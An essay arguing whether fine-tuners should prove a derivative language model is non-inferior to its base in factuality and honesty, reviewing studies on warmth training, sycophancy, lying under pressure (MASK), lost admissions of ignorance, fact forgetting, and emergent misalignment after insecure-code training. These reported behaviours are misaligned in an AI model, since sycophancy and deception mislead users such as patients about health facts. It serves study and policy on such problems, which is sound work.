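# Should fine-tuned models have to show they are no worse than their base model?

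## What "no worse than the base model" means

A company wants to offer a chatbot to people with diabetes. It can't afford to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads one that a larger developer has published. It trains this model for a few days on several thousand conversations in a patient, encouraging tone and puts the result in an app under its own name. The app sounds much better than the original, but its answers about insulin may be less reliable, and the company may never have checked. Researchers at Oxford have found that training chatbots to sound warm can make them less accurate, even if nobody intends it.

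Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, usually on a dataset much smaller than the original one, to change its knowledge, skills or style. The existing model is the base model, and the organisation that trained and released it is the upstream developer. The company that fine-tunes it is the fine-tuner, and the resulting model is a derivative model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the wider term "downstream developer", which also covers people who build software around a model without changing the model itself. One of the paper's examples is Meditron, a medical adaptation of Meta's Llama models.

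A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine which word it produces next. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small additional set, which takes much less memory and computing power. A small addition can still change behaviour a good deal. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned a Llama model with each method on general-knowledge questions, and the model became much less likely to admit that it could not answer.

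Rewriting the prompt or giving the model documents to consult doesn't change its weights, so neither produces a derivative model. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg place these techniques at the low end of a scale of customisation, with fine-tuning near the top and distillation above it. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The term "derivative model" fits the result poorly because the smaller model need not contain any of the larger one's weights, and Hacker and Holweg would treat it as a new model.

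How the fine-tuner accesses the weights also matters. Some developers keep them private and sell fine-tuning through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the new model stays on the developer's servers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reproduces the log of one such job at OpenAI, in which the company evaluates the new model against its usage policies before activating it. A model could pass this kind of check, which covers what it will help with, and still get more facts wrong than its base model.

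With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, the upstream developer lacks even that check and may never learn that the derivative exists. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a provider can detect a deliberately harmful fine-tuning job on its own servers and revoke the resulting model, but can do neither once the weights are public. Downloading has an advantage for a well-meaning company, because, as Williams and colleagues note, someone who holds the weights may be better equipped to find and fix problems. Either way, the company can usually ask the old and new models the same questions, and comparing their answers requires little else.

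### Factual accuracy and honesty

A model can become less truthful by becoming less factual or less honest. Factuality is how closely its statements match the facts. Honesty is how closely they match what it internally represents as true, including whether it says so when it does not know. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes the same distinction but calls factuality "truthfulness".

Suppose someone asks the diabetes chatbot whether cinnamon can replace insulin, and it correctly says no. Another user writes that she has stopped her insulin, feels wonderful on cinnamon and is certain that it works, and the chatbot congratulates her. The model still has the correct answer, but a little social pressure was enough to make it say the opposite. Researchers call agreeing with a user's false belief sycophancy. If the chatbot had instead learned an outdated dosing table from its training conversations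 and repeated the figures to everyone, however they asked, it would be honest but wrong.

Measuring honesty requires some way to establish what a model "believes". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. The researchers wrote 1,500 test cases, each built on a checkable proposition, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. For each case, they gave the model one prompt that created a reason to state a falsehood, then asked about the same proposition several times in neutral wording. They counted a reply under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers, but they did not count evasive replies as lies.

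Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All of these models are now out of date, but a fine-tuner who reports only accuracy can still show an improvement and miss a loss of honesty.

The definition has limits. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge (the model can tell what it knows from what it does not) and self-expression (its answers reflect this). Outsiders can directly observe only the answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true. In practice, a duty that mentions honesty would have to name a test, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, and accept that test's definition of belief.

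### What a fine-tuner would have to show

No finite test can prove that a fine-tuned model is exactly as good as its base. A fine-tuner who tries both on fifty questions and finds no significant difference has shown very little, because a test that small would miss all but a large loss. Medical statisticians met this problem when they compared new drugs with established ones, and they developed the non-inferiority test to deal with it. The tester first fixes a margin, which is the largest loss she will accept. She then assumes that the new product is worse by at least that much, and has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. With a margin of two percentage points, a fine-tuned model that scored one point below its base passes only if the data also make a true loss of two points or more implausible. Having too little data therefore makes this test harder to pass, whereas in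 an ordinary test for differences it makes a loss easier to miss.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to medical algorithms whose makers keep changing them. Under their definition, an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. A duty to be no worse doesn't require improvement, but it should still require the model to pass on each measure separately. Otherwise, a chatbot's gains in medical knowledge could offset a new habit of flattering its users.

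With these terms in place, the proposed duty reads as follows:

> Before releasing a derivative model, a fine-tuner must show that the version to be released is non-inferior to its base model in factuality and in honesty, within a margin fixed for each before testing. The fine-tuner must publish the result with the model, give the test records to the regulator on request, and repeat the test before releasing any later version with changed weights.

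Offering a model through an app counts as release, just as publishing its weights does, so the duty applies to the diabetes company even though it never publishes its model. It does not apply to a researcher who fine-tunes a model and keeps it in the laboratory. The test has to come before release because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. The duty requires a model to be no worse than its base model, but does not set a particular level of accuracy.

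Two existing proposals come close to this duty. In an appendix on other industries, Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner could be required to show that a modified model "meets safety benchmarks like the original (or to an agreed standard)", much as the maker of a generic drug must show equivalence to the brand-name product. They offer this as an analogy, and their actual recommendations are voluntary guidance, rules for upstream developers, and close monitoring of downstream ones. Hacker and Holweg advise organisations to test the original model, repeat the same tests on the modified one and analyse the differences. The duty needs this procedure, but they recommend it mainly for tracing who caused a fault, and they set no limit on how much worse the modified model may score.

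### Which model is the base?

Upstream developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a raw pretrained model. They then train it to follow instructions, decline some requests and admit when it doesn't know something. Many publish both versions, and writers on the subject use "base model" for either. Shi and colleagues use "base LLM" for an instruction-tuned Llama, whereas *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety losses in published fine-tunes, uses "base" only for the version before instruction training and lists the instruction-tuned version separately as a reference. Hacker and Holweg use "base model" interchangeably with "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model".

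The choice of comparator can decide the result. Developers typically use the later stage to train models to be honest, according to Shi and colleagues, so a derivative that had lost most of that honesty might still do no worse than the raw model. The duty as worded above requires comparison with the model the fine-tuner started from, which is usually the instruction-tuned one. This leaves a gap, because a company that starts from the raw model faces an easier comparison than a competitor that starts from the instruction-tuned one.

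A third candidate is the fine-tuner's own previous release. Suppose the margin is two points and each update of the diabetes chatbot lowers its accuracy by one point. Given enough test questions, every update can pass against the one before, and after ten updates the chatbot is ten points worse than the original. Drug statisticians call this "bio-creep". Feng and colleagues simulated simple rules that compared each update with either the first approved version or the latest one. They found that gradual decline was common unless the rule also controlled errors across the whole series of tests, because anyone who tests often enough will eventually pass a bad update by luck. A fixed comparator at least limits the total decline, but a company that has improved its model for years could then give up most of the gain and still comply.

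The same thing can happen between companies. People fine-tune models that are already fine-tunes and upload the result, and others start from there. If each of them is responsible only for losses relative to the model they started from, small permitted losses add up along the chain without anyone breaking the rule. Comparing every model with the original release would stop that, but it would make the last fine-tuner responsible for losses that somebody else caused.

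EU law does not settle which stage of the upstream developer's work a derivative should have to match. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, and says that "different considerations apply" once another actor modifies it.

### The case for the duty and the case against

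The main argument for the duty is that the fine-tuner makes the change and is in the best position to test it. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing safety losses, calls the developer who did the fine-tuning "the party best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". That developer has the training data and knows what the product is for. The upstream developer's tests are not a substitute, because they describe the model before fine-tuning, and no upstream developer can foresee every use of its weights. Later users are in an even worse position to test the change. *Safety Direction Adapter* points out that organisations take fine-tunes from public repositories without repeating the original safety work. These organisations often have an incomplete account of how the supplier made the models.

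The arguments against this are the number of fine-tuners and the cost to each. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them made by individuals and small firms. Williams and colleagues expect that compliance costs would keep some fine-tuners out of the market and that others would ignore the rule. In early 2025 they found verified cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". Hacker and Holweg concede that their full programme of testing and documentation could be prohibitive for small companies. Many of those who paid for a test would also learn that nothing had gone wrong. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave less harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, while the open models gave more harmful ones. That result concerns safety, not honesty, but it shows that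 the direction of change is hard to predict. This could be a reason either to spare fine-tuners the expense of testing or to require it.

Another objection, which would remain even if testing were free, is that the base model may be poor. In the early-2025 results of Ren and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 lied under pressure in 53.5% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 28%. A DeepSeek-V3 derivative that lied in half of all cases would satisfy the duty, while a Llama derivative that lied in 40% would fail it, although its users would hear fewer lies. A relative standard measures what the fine-tuner did to the model, which is a fair basis for blame, but a patient who asks about insulin needs to know how reliable the answer is. The "agreed standard" that Williams and colleagues mention in passing would address this, but someone would have to set it.

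### Existing law

The EU does not require fine-tuners to show that their model is no worse than its base model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a fine-tuner takes on the obligations of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the documentation covers only the changes and the new training data, not a comparison with the base model. A company can also take on provider duties by modifying an AI system that the law classes as high-risk, but that depends on what the system is for, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. California's disclosure law for frontier AI mainly covers models above a very high threshold of training compute, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream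 Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. For open-weight models in public repositories, they propose a voluntary safety card that would disclose which upstream models and data shaped the model, where its safety training came from and how it behaved under realistic misuse.

People looking for a precedent for such a duty usually turn to medical device law, because US regulators already decide whether a new device is as safe and effective as one on the market. Those regulators have also had to work out what happens to that decision when the device is software that its maker keeps retraining.

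## Chatbots trained to sound warm

The case for requiring fine-tuners to test for a loss of truthfulness depends first on whether ordinary fine-tuning causes one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five existing models to sound friendlier and compared them with the originals. Their study is useful evidence because they set out to change only the tone. In effect, they ran the kind of before-and-after test that a duty to test would require of a company.

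### How the researchers made and tested the models

The researchers drew their training material from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They removed unsuitable content and took a sample of 1,617 conversations, balanced across kinds of request (factual, creative, technical and so on). GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in these conversations in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reproduces the instructions GPT-4o was given, which were to add empathy and reassurance and adopt the tone of a "closest and most supportive friend" without changing the facts. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the rewriting had preserved the content.

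The researchers trained five models this way: the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They used LoRA for the four open-weight models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the training data) and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two. Their warmth score estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "my friend said" than "the stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

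Each original model and its warm version then answered questions from four sets. The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams). They reworded the MedQA questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The fourth set, "Disinfo", has 125 questions on conspiracy theories and other disinformation from the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues.

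GPT-4o graded the models' free-form answers. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of 235 by hand. GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90% of the time and with the other 86%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time. The grading instructions were lenient and let an answer pass if any part of it matched the correct one, so a warm answer that digressed before getting the question right would not count as an error.

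### How much accuracy the models lost

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. After warmth training, the average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets, the overall increase was 7.43 points. The original models made fairly few mistakes, so in relative terms errors rose by about 60% on average.

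The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), includes two answers to a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answers no and explains that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model suggests that they "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and cites declassified documents as support for the idea.

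The researchers also added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference, and admiration for the chatbot narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed emotion.

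These averages seem hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. The preprint's breakdown by model helps explain the difference. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
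| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The abstract's range fits the worse cases, not the typical one. Only Mistral-Small lost more than ten points on plain questions, and only Qwen came close to losing thirty, which happened when a sad user stated a false belief. GPT-4o, initially the most accurate of the five, lost less than ten in every column. A user's sadness widened the gap for Qwen and both Llamas but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the finding about sad users rests on three of the five models.

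The press release wrongly reports percentage points as per cent. It says that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", well below the 60% average increase in the paper.

The error rates also leave out a drop in refusals on medical prompts. The researchers excluded refusals from the count, except on Disinfo, where they treated a refusal as correct. The original Llama 8B declined 708 of 14,000 medical prompts, counting every variation of each question, and the warm version declined 56. For Llama 70B, refusals fell from 633 to 50. Some of those refusals were probably caution, but others may have been admissions that the model could not answer, and a test of honesty would have to count those admissions.

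### Other explanations, and what the usual benchmarks missed

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for general damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Scores hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

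Answer length was another possible explanation, because the warm models wrote shorter answers (an average of 734 characters, against 877) and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the overall effect only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

As the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this "cold" training, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Llama 70B improved, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. Something about the warm replies therefore seems to have caused the extra errors, at least in these three models, although the researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

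The first lesson for a duty to test is that a fine-tuner's good intentions don't predict the result. Nobody in this study trained a model on false statements or asked it to flatter anyone. A rule covering only fine-tuning with an obviously risky purpose would have missed all five models.

The second is that the choice of test matters a great deal. The diabetes company might reasonably run MMLU before and after fine-tuning, see the same score and release its chatbot. Llama 8B's results show how misleading a single set of questions can be. It was the only model whose MMLU score fell, yet it lost almost nothing on plain questions from the four main sets and 13 points when the user mentioned feeling low. A test meant to protect patients would need to include questions from patients who are worried or mistaken.

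Companies with far more resources have missed this kind of change too. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. The company admits in *expanding on sycophancy* that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that a small trial with users seemed to go well. Some of its expert testers had been uneasy about the new tone, but they had not explicitly looked for sycophancy.

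When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer that August, it said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The duty would require a similar comparison, but with a margin fixed in advance and a published result.

### Was it the warmth or the training?

The most direct challenge to the Oxford explanation came in October 2026. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen et al., 2026) pointed out that the Oxford study lacked an obvious control, which was training on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. Cold training is not quite a substitute, because it also changes the style.

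They built a larger ShareGPT sample of 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Two of the models, Qwen3 and a version of it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, are newer than any in the Oxford study. The table gives the change from the base model in points, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones.

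| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Training on the untouched replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Warmth seems to have lowered Llama's and Qwen3's TriviaQA scores by an extra four points, but the other tests show no such pattern. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues blame the mismatch between training on long conversations and testing on single factual questions. The honesty scores are harder to interpret because they rest on only 125 cases, and Qwen3's doubled after either kind of training.

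Both studies may be right. The Oxford researchers ran their cold control only on their larger models, while the new results come entirely from small ones, which may be easier to damage with any training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, trained for one epoch instead of two, and scored TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice. Training a large model on the untouched replies would be the cleanest way to settle the question, but nobody has done it yet.

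The disagreement affects how a company that wants a friendly chatbot should choose its training data, but it matters less for the duty. If warmth is the cause, a seemingly harmless change of style can make a model less accurate. If the conversations are the cause, training that isn't meant to change the model's style can also make it less accurate, which is a reason to apply the duty to all fine-tuning, not just fine-tuning for certain purposes.

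Better training data can avoid much of the loss. In a second experiment, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tasks in their tests. After training on warm answers to these examples, Llama kept its scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But its score on the MASK honesty test fell from 50% to 27%, and the other two models' scores on that test fell by 9 and 13 points. When the researchers varied the tone by subject, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones for people in distress, the honesty scores of Llama and DeepSeek-R1 fell less and Qwen3's rose.

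Cheung and Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion about safety in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. Ordinary warmth training made some of their four small models less resistant to harmful requests, while training on more carefully designed conversations kept the warmth without reducing resistance.

### From the laboratory to real products

All five Oxford models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The problem also appeared in tests on the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, but Shi, Mehreen and colleagues caution that results from small models may not carry over to larger or commercial ones. GPT-4o's smaller losses could mean that this kind of training harms more capable models less, but that is only a guess because the study included just one such model.

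The researchers also fine-tuned the models themselves. They used common settings and made no attempt to protect accuracy, whereas a careful company might mix in factual examples or discard a version that did badly. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that commercial training may be more sophisticated, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. They also argue that their approach was conservative in some respects, because companion apps may train on much more intimate conversations than ShareGPT contains. They believe that many developers of such apps will use methods like theirs, but they did not survey any. The study therefore shows that a common method can cause this harm, but not how many products on the market have suffered it.

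### A prompt can have the same effect

A company can also make a chatbot warmer without training, by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text an app places before every conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. The losses in accuracy were generally smaller and less consistent than those from fine-tuning. With the warm prompt, Qwen lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, compared with 9.7 and 13.2 after fine-tuning. Llama 70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions but lost up to 12 in some tests with false beliefs.

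The prompt lowered scores more in other models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues gave the Oxford prompt to Llama 8B, and its MedQA score fell from 55% to 43%. Warmth training had lowered the same model's score on that test by only three points. The prompt also halved its score on a separate test of medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, although some of that drop may be an artefact of exact-match scoring, which could penalise a chattier answer.

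The duty as worded applies only when someone changes a model's weights. Instead of fine-tuning, the diabetes company could instruct the base model to behave like the user's closest friend, and it would not have to run any test, even if its patients got worse answers as a result. Extending the duty to prompts would close this gap, but the duty would then apply to a huge number of developers, many of whom reword their prompts all the time.

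Prompts also complicate the test for models the duty does cover. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues told Llama 8B to put accuracy before tone, its honesty score rose from 50% to 85%. A fine-tuner could use such an instruction to pass the test and then leave it out of the product. For an app, the obvious answer is to test the model with the prompt its users will get. Published weights have no such prompt, because everyone who downloads the model writes their own.

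There is still a case for treating prompting and fine-tuning differently. A company can correct a bad prompt in minutes, and the prompt affects only its own app, whereas a fine-tuned model that it has published may end up in many other products. This argument is much weaker for a company like the one in the example, which does not publish its model and could do its patients the same harm with either method.

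## Fine-tuning, invented facts and lost honesty

The warmth experiments changed how a model talks, but many companies fine-tune to teach a model new information, such as the names and doses of recently approved drugs. This can also make the model less truthful. It can start getting facts wrong that it used to get right, or stop admitting when it doesn't know something. In the strangest cases, it becomes deceptive about subjects that never came up in training. A duty to test would have to catch all of these problems, and how burdensome it is depends partly on how easily a fine-tuner can fix them.

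### How new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, took simple questions from Wikipedia data, such as which city is a country's capital. They put each question to the model 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model answered correctly every time and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on other known facts left out of the training data.

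The researchers used three small models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The figures here are for the smallest, and the others showed the same pattern. During the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers trained it on known facts alone, it finished at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

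There are several possible reasons. Training rewards the model for answering every question, so it might learn to answer even when it lacks the information. It might have limited room for facts, so that learning new ones erases old ones. Or it might store similar things in overlapping ways, so that changing one also changes the others.

To find out which, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by 39 points when it learned a million places with realistic names, but never by more than four when it learned codes. A habit of always answering or a shortage of room should have done similar damage in both cases, so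 the result points to overlap. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for two mixtures of word and code, and 2.1 for codes.

The researchers explain this with a simple mathematical model of memory. Each subject has a key, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. When training teaches the network an answer about a new subject, it also shifts the scores of the possible answers about an old subject:

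> shift = learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap between the two keys

Bergadena's key overlaps heavily with Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the network's answer for Milan a little towards Greece. Over many new facts, the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the product of their number and their average squared overlap with the old subject. The network gets an old fact wrong once the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many points a given model will lose.

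The study did not test drug names, but if they behave like place names, training the diabetes chatbot on a new insulin would mostly risk introducing errors in its answers about insulins with similar names. A general-knowledge test could easily miss those errors, so the company would need to test the chatbot on older drugs with names similar to the new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, saved a frozen copy, and then trained on all the facts with a penalty for drifting from the copy's predictions. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by only 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. LoRA and several other common ways of limiting changes to the weights left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Training only the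 attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned only 1% of the new ones. Attention-only training would suit a company that wants to change only the format or style of the answers.

The damage was smaller when the training data was more ordinary. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a loss of about 2.5 points, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. The researchers also report a 7.4-point loss for ordinary fine-tuning, but they measure it from the highest score that any version reached during training, not from the base model's score.

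### Models that stop admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to say it doesn't know. A habit of always answering fits this problem well, though it may not explain forgotten facts. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it rarely said it didn't know. They wanted to find out whether the model could no longer recognise unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises, or still recognised them but had stopped saying they were unanswerable.

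One clue was that the model's honesty recovered substantially after only 60 steps of further training on examples that included "I don't know" replies. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the model had to learn the distinction from scratch.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A probe trained on the base model still worked well on the fine-tuned model without any adjustment. The signal had survived in much the same form, but the model's answers no longer reflected it, which makes this a loss of honesty even if the model has forgotten nothing. The probe result is weaker evidence than the recovery, however, because unanswerable questions may share quirks of wording that a classifier can detect whether or not the model uses them.

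Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the model without retraining it. Their method finds neurons that matter for honest answers but not for the new task, returns them to their base-model values and makes small corrections so that they still work with the rest of the model. It needed 256 examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor, and accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.65% to 30.3%. They report that it recovered about a third of the lost honesty, so a model repaired this way could still fail a comparison with its base model.

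### When accurate training text makes things worse

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether it is safe to train only on accurate text, as the diabetes company might assume of accurate medical text. The study used three chat models of about 7 billion parameters, which had to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers trained some copies of each model on Wikipedia text and others on text the model itself had written, after removing the claims that a probe of its activations classed as false. The table gives the percentage of claims in each model's new answers that Wikipedia supported, first for the base model, then after training on Wikipedia, then after training on the model's own filtered text.

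| Task | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30 / 55 / 77 | 26 / 36 / 62 | 32 / 33 / 66 |
| Plots | 14 / 34 / 71 | 29 / 21 / 52 | 47 / 26 / 59 |
| Medical terms | 35 / 57 / 69 | 44 / 44 / 61 | 33 / 49 / 65 |

Training on Wikipedia made the answers less accurate in two of the nine cases, both involving plots. Training on the model's own text made them more accurate in all nine and always did better than Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia was the more accurate source. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia contains many claims the model has never learned, and that training on them makes it more likely to produce similar claims about subjects it has learned little about. In support of this, choosing training text by the model's own beliefs generally helped most with obscure subjects.

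This doesn't contradict the experiment with invented places. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether a model kept facts it had already learned, while the Wikipedia experiment also covered subjects that had barely appeared in its training data, where a tendency to guess could do more harm.

These results also show that fine-tuning can make a model more factual, although part of the improvement came from the model saying less. The base Mistral model made about 63 claims per biography and declined 1% of requests. After training on its own filtered text, it made about ten claims and declined 29%. When the researchers instead shortened the training texts by the same amount by removing claims at random, accuracy still rose from 30% to 53%, so about half of the total improvement didn't depend on which claims were removed. A patient who asks about a drug's side effects and gets one correct sentence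 hasn't necessarily received a better answer, so a factuality test should also record how much the model says and how often it declines.

### Smaller steps for unfamiliar material

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tried to prevent damage by changing only the size of the training steps. The learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the latest batch of training text. Under some standard mathematical assumptions, they proved that the harm one small step can do to older abilities is at most a constant times:

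> learning rate × √loss

The loss is usually highest early in training, when the material is least familiar, so a constant learning rate allows the most harm then. The paper's method, FINCH, divides the learning rate by the square root of the loss, which keeps the limit on harm roughly constant. The model takes small steps at first and larger ones as the loss falls.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 fictional authors, on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician. They tested each result on TruthfulQA and on HaluEval, where a model must pick out the invented answer from a pair. They also asked the model how confident it was in its TruthfulQA answers and calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its confidence and whether it was right, so higher is worse. The table shows the change from the base model in points, first for ordinary fine-tuning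 and then for FINCH.

| Training material | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional authors | −13.9 / −2.6 | −9.8 / +3.3 | +14.7 / +9.1 |
| Chemistry | −5.9 / +0.2 | −15.3 / −0.6 | +1.4 / +2.6 |
| Galician | −7.8 / −4.0 | −18.8 / +6.7 | +6.2 / +3.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both accuracy scores every time, even though none of the training material was false in the way bad medical advice is. FINCH avoided most of the loss and taught the model about the fictional authors about as well, scoring 83.3% on a test of those facts against 83.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA again offered little protection, and the model's TruthfulQA score fell 16.4 points after training on the fictional authors.

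With a margin of two points, though, the FINCH models trained on the authors and on Galician would still fail on TruthfulQA. All three FINCH models also became worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct, and the chemistry model worsened more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. That is a problem for honesty as well as accuracy, since a patient is more likely to act on a wrong answer if the chatbot claims to be 95% sure. Prashant and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

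### From bad code to deception

Fine-tuning on one subject can also cause harmful behaviour in unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every reply contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. A GPT-4o judge classed about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, and none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

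The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or when the users in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching. They therefore suspect the model responds to the apparent intent behind the training replies as well as their content.

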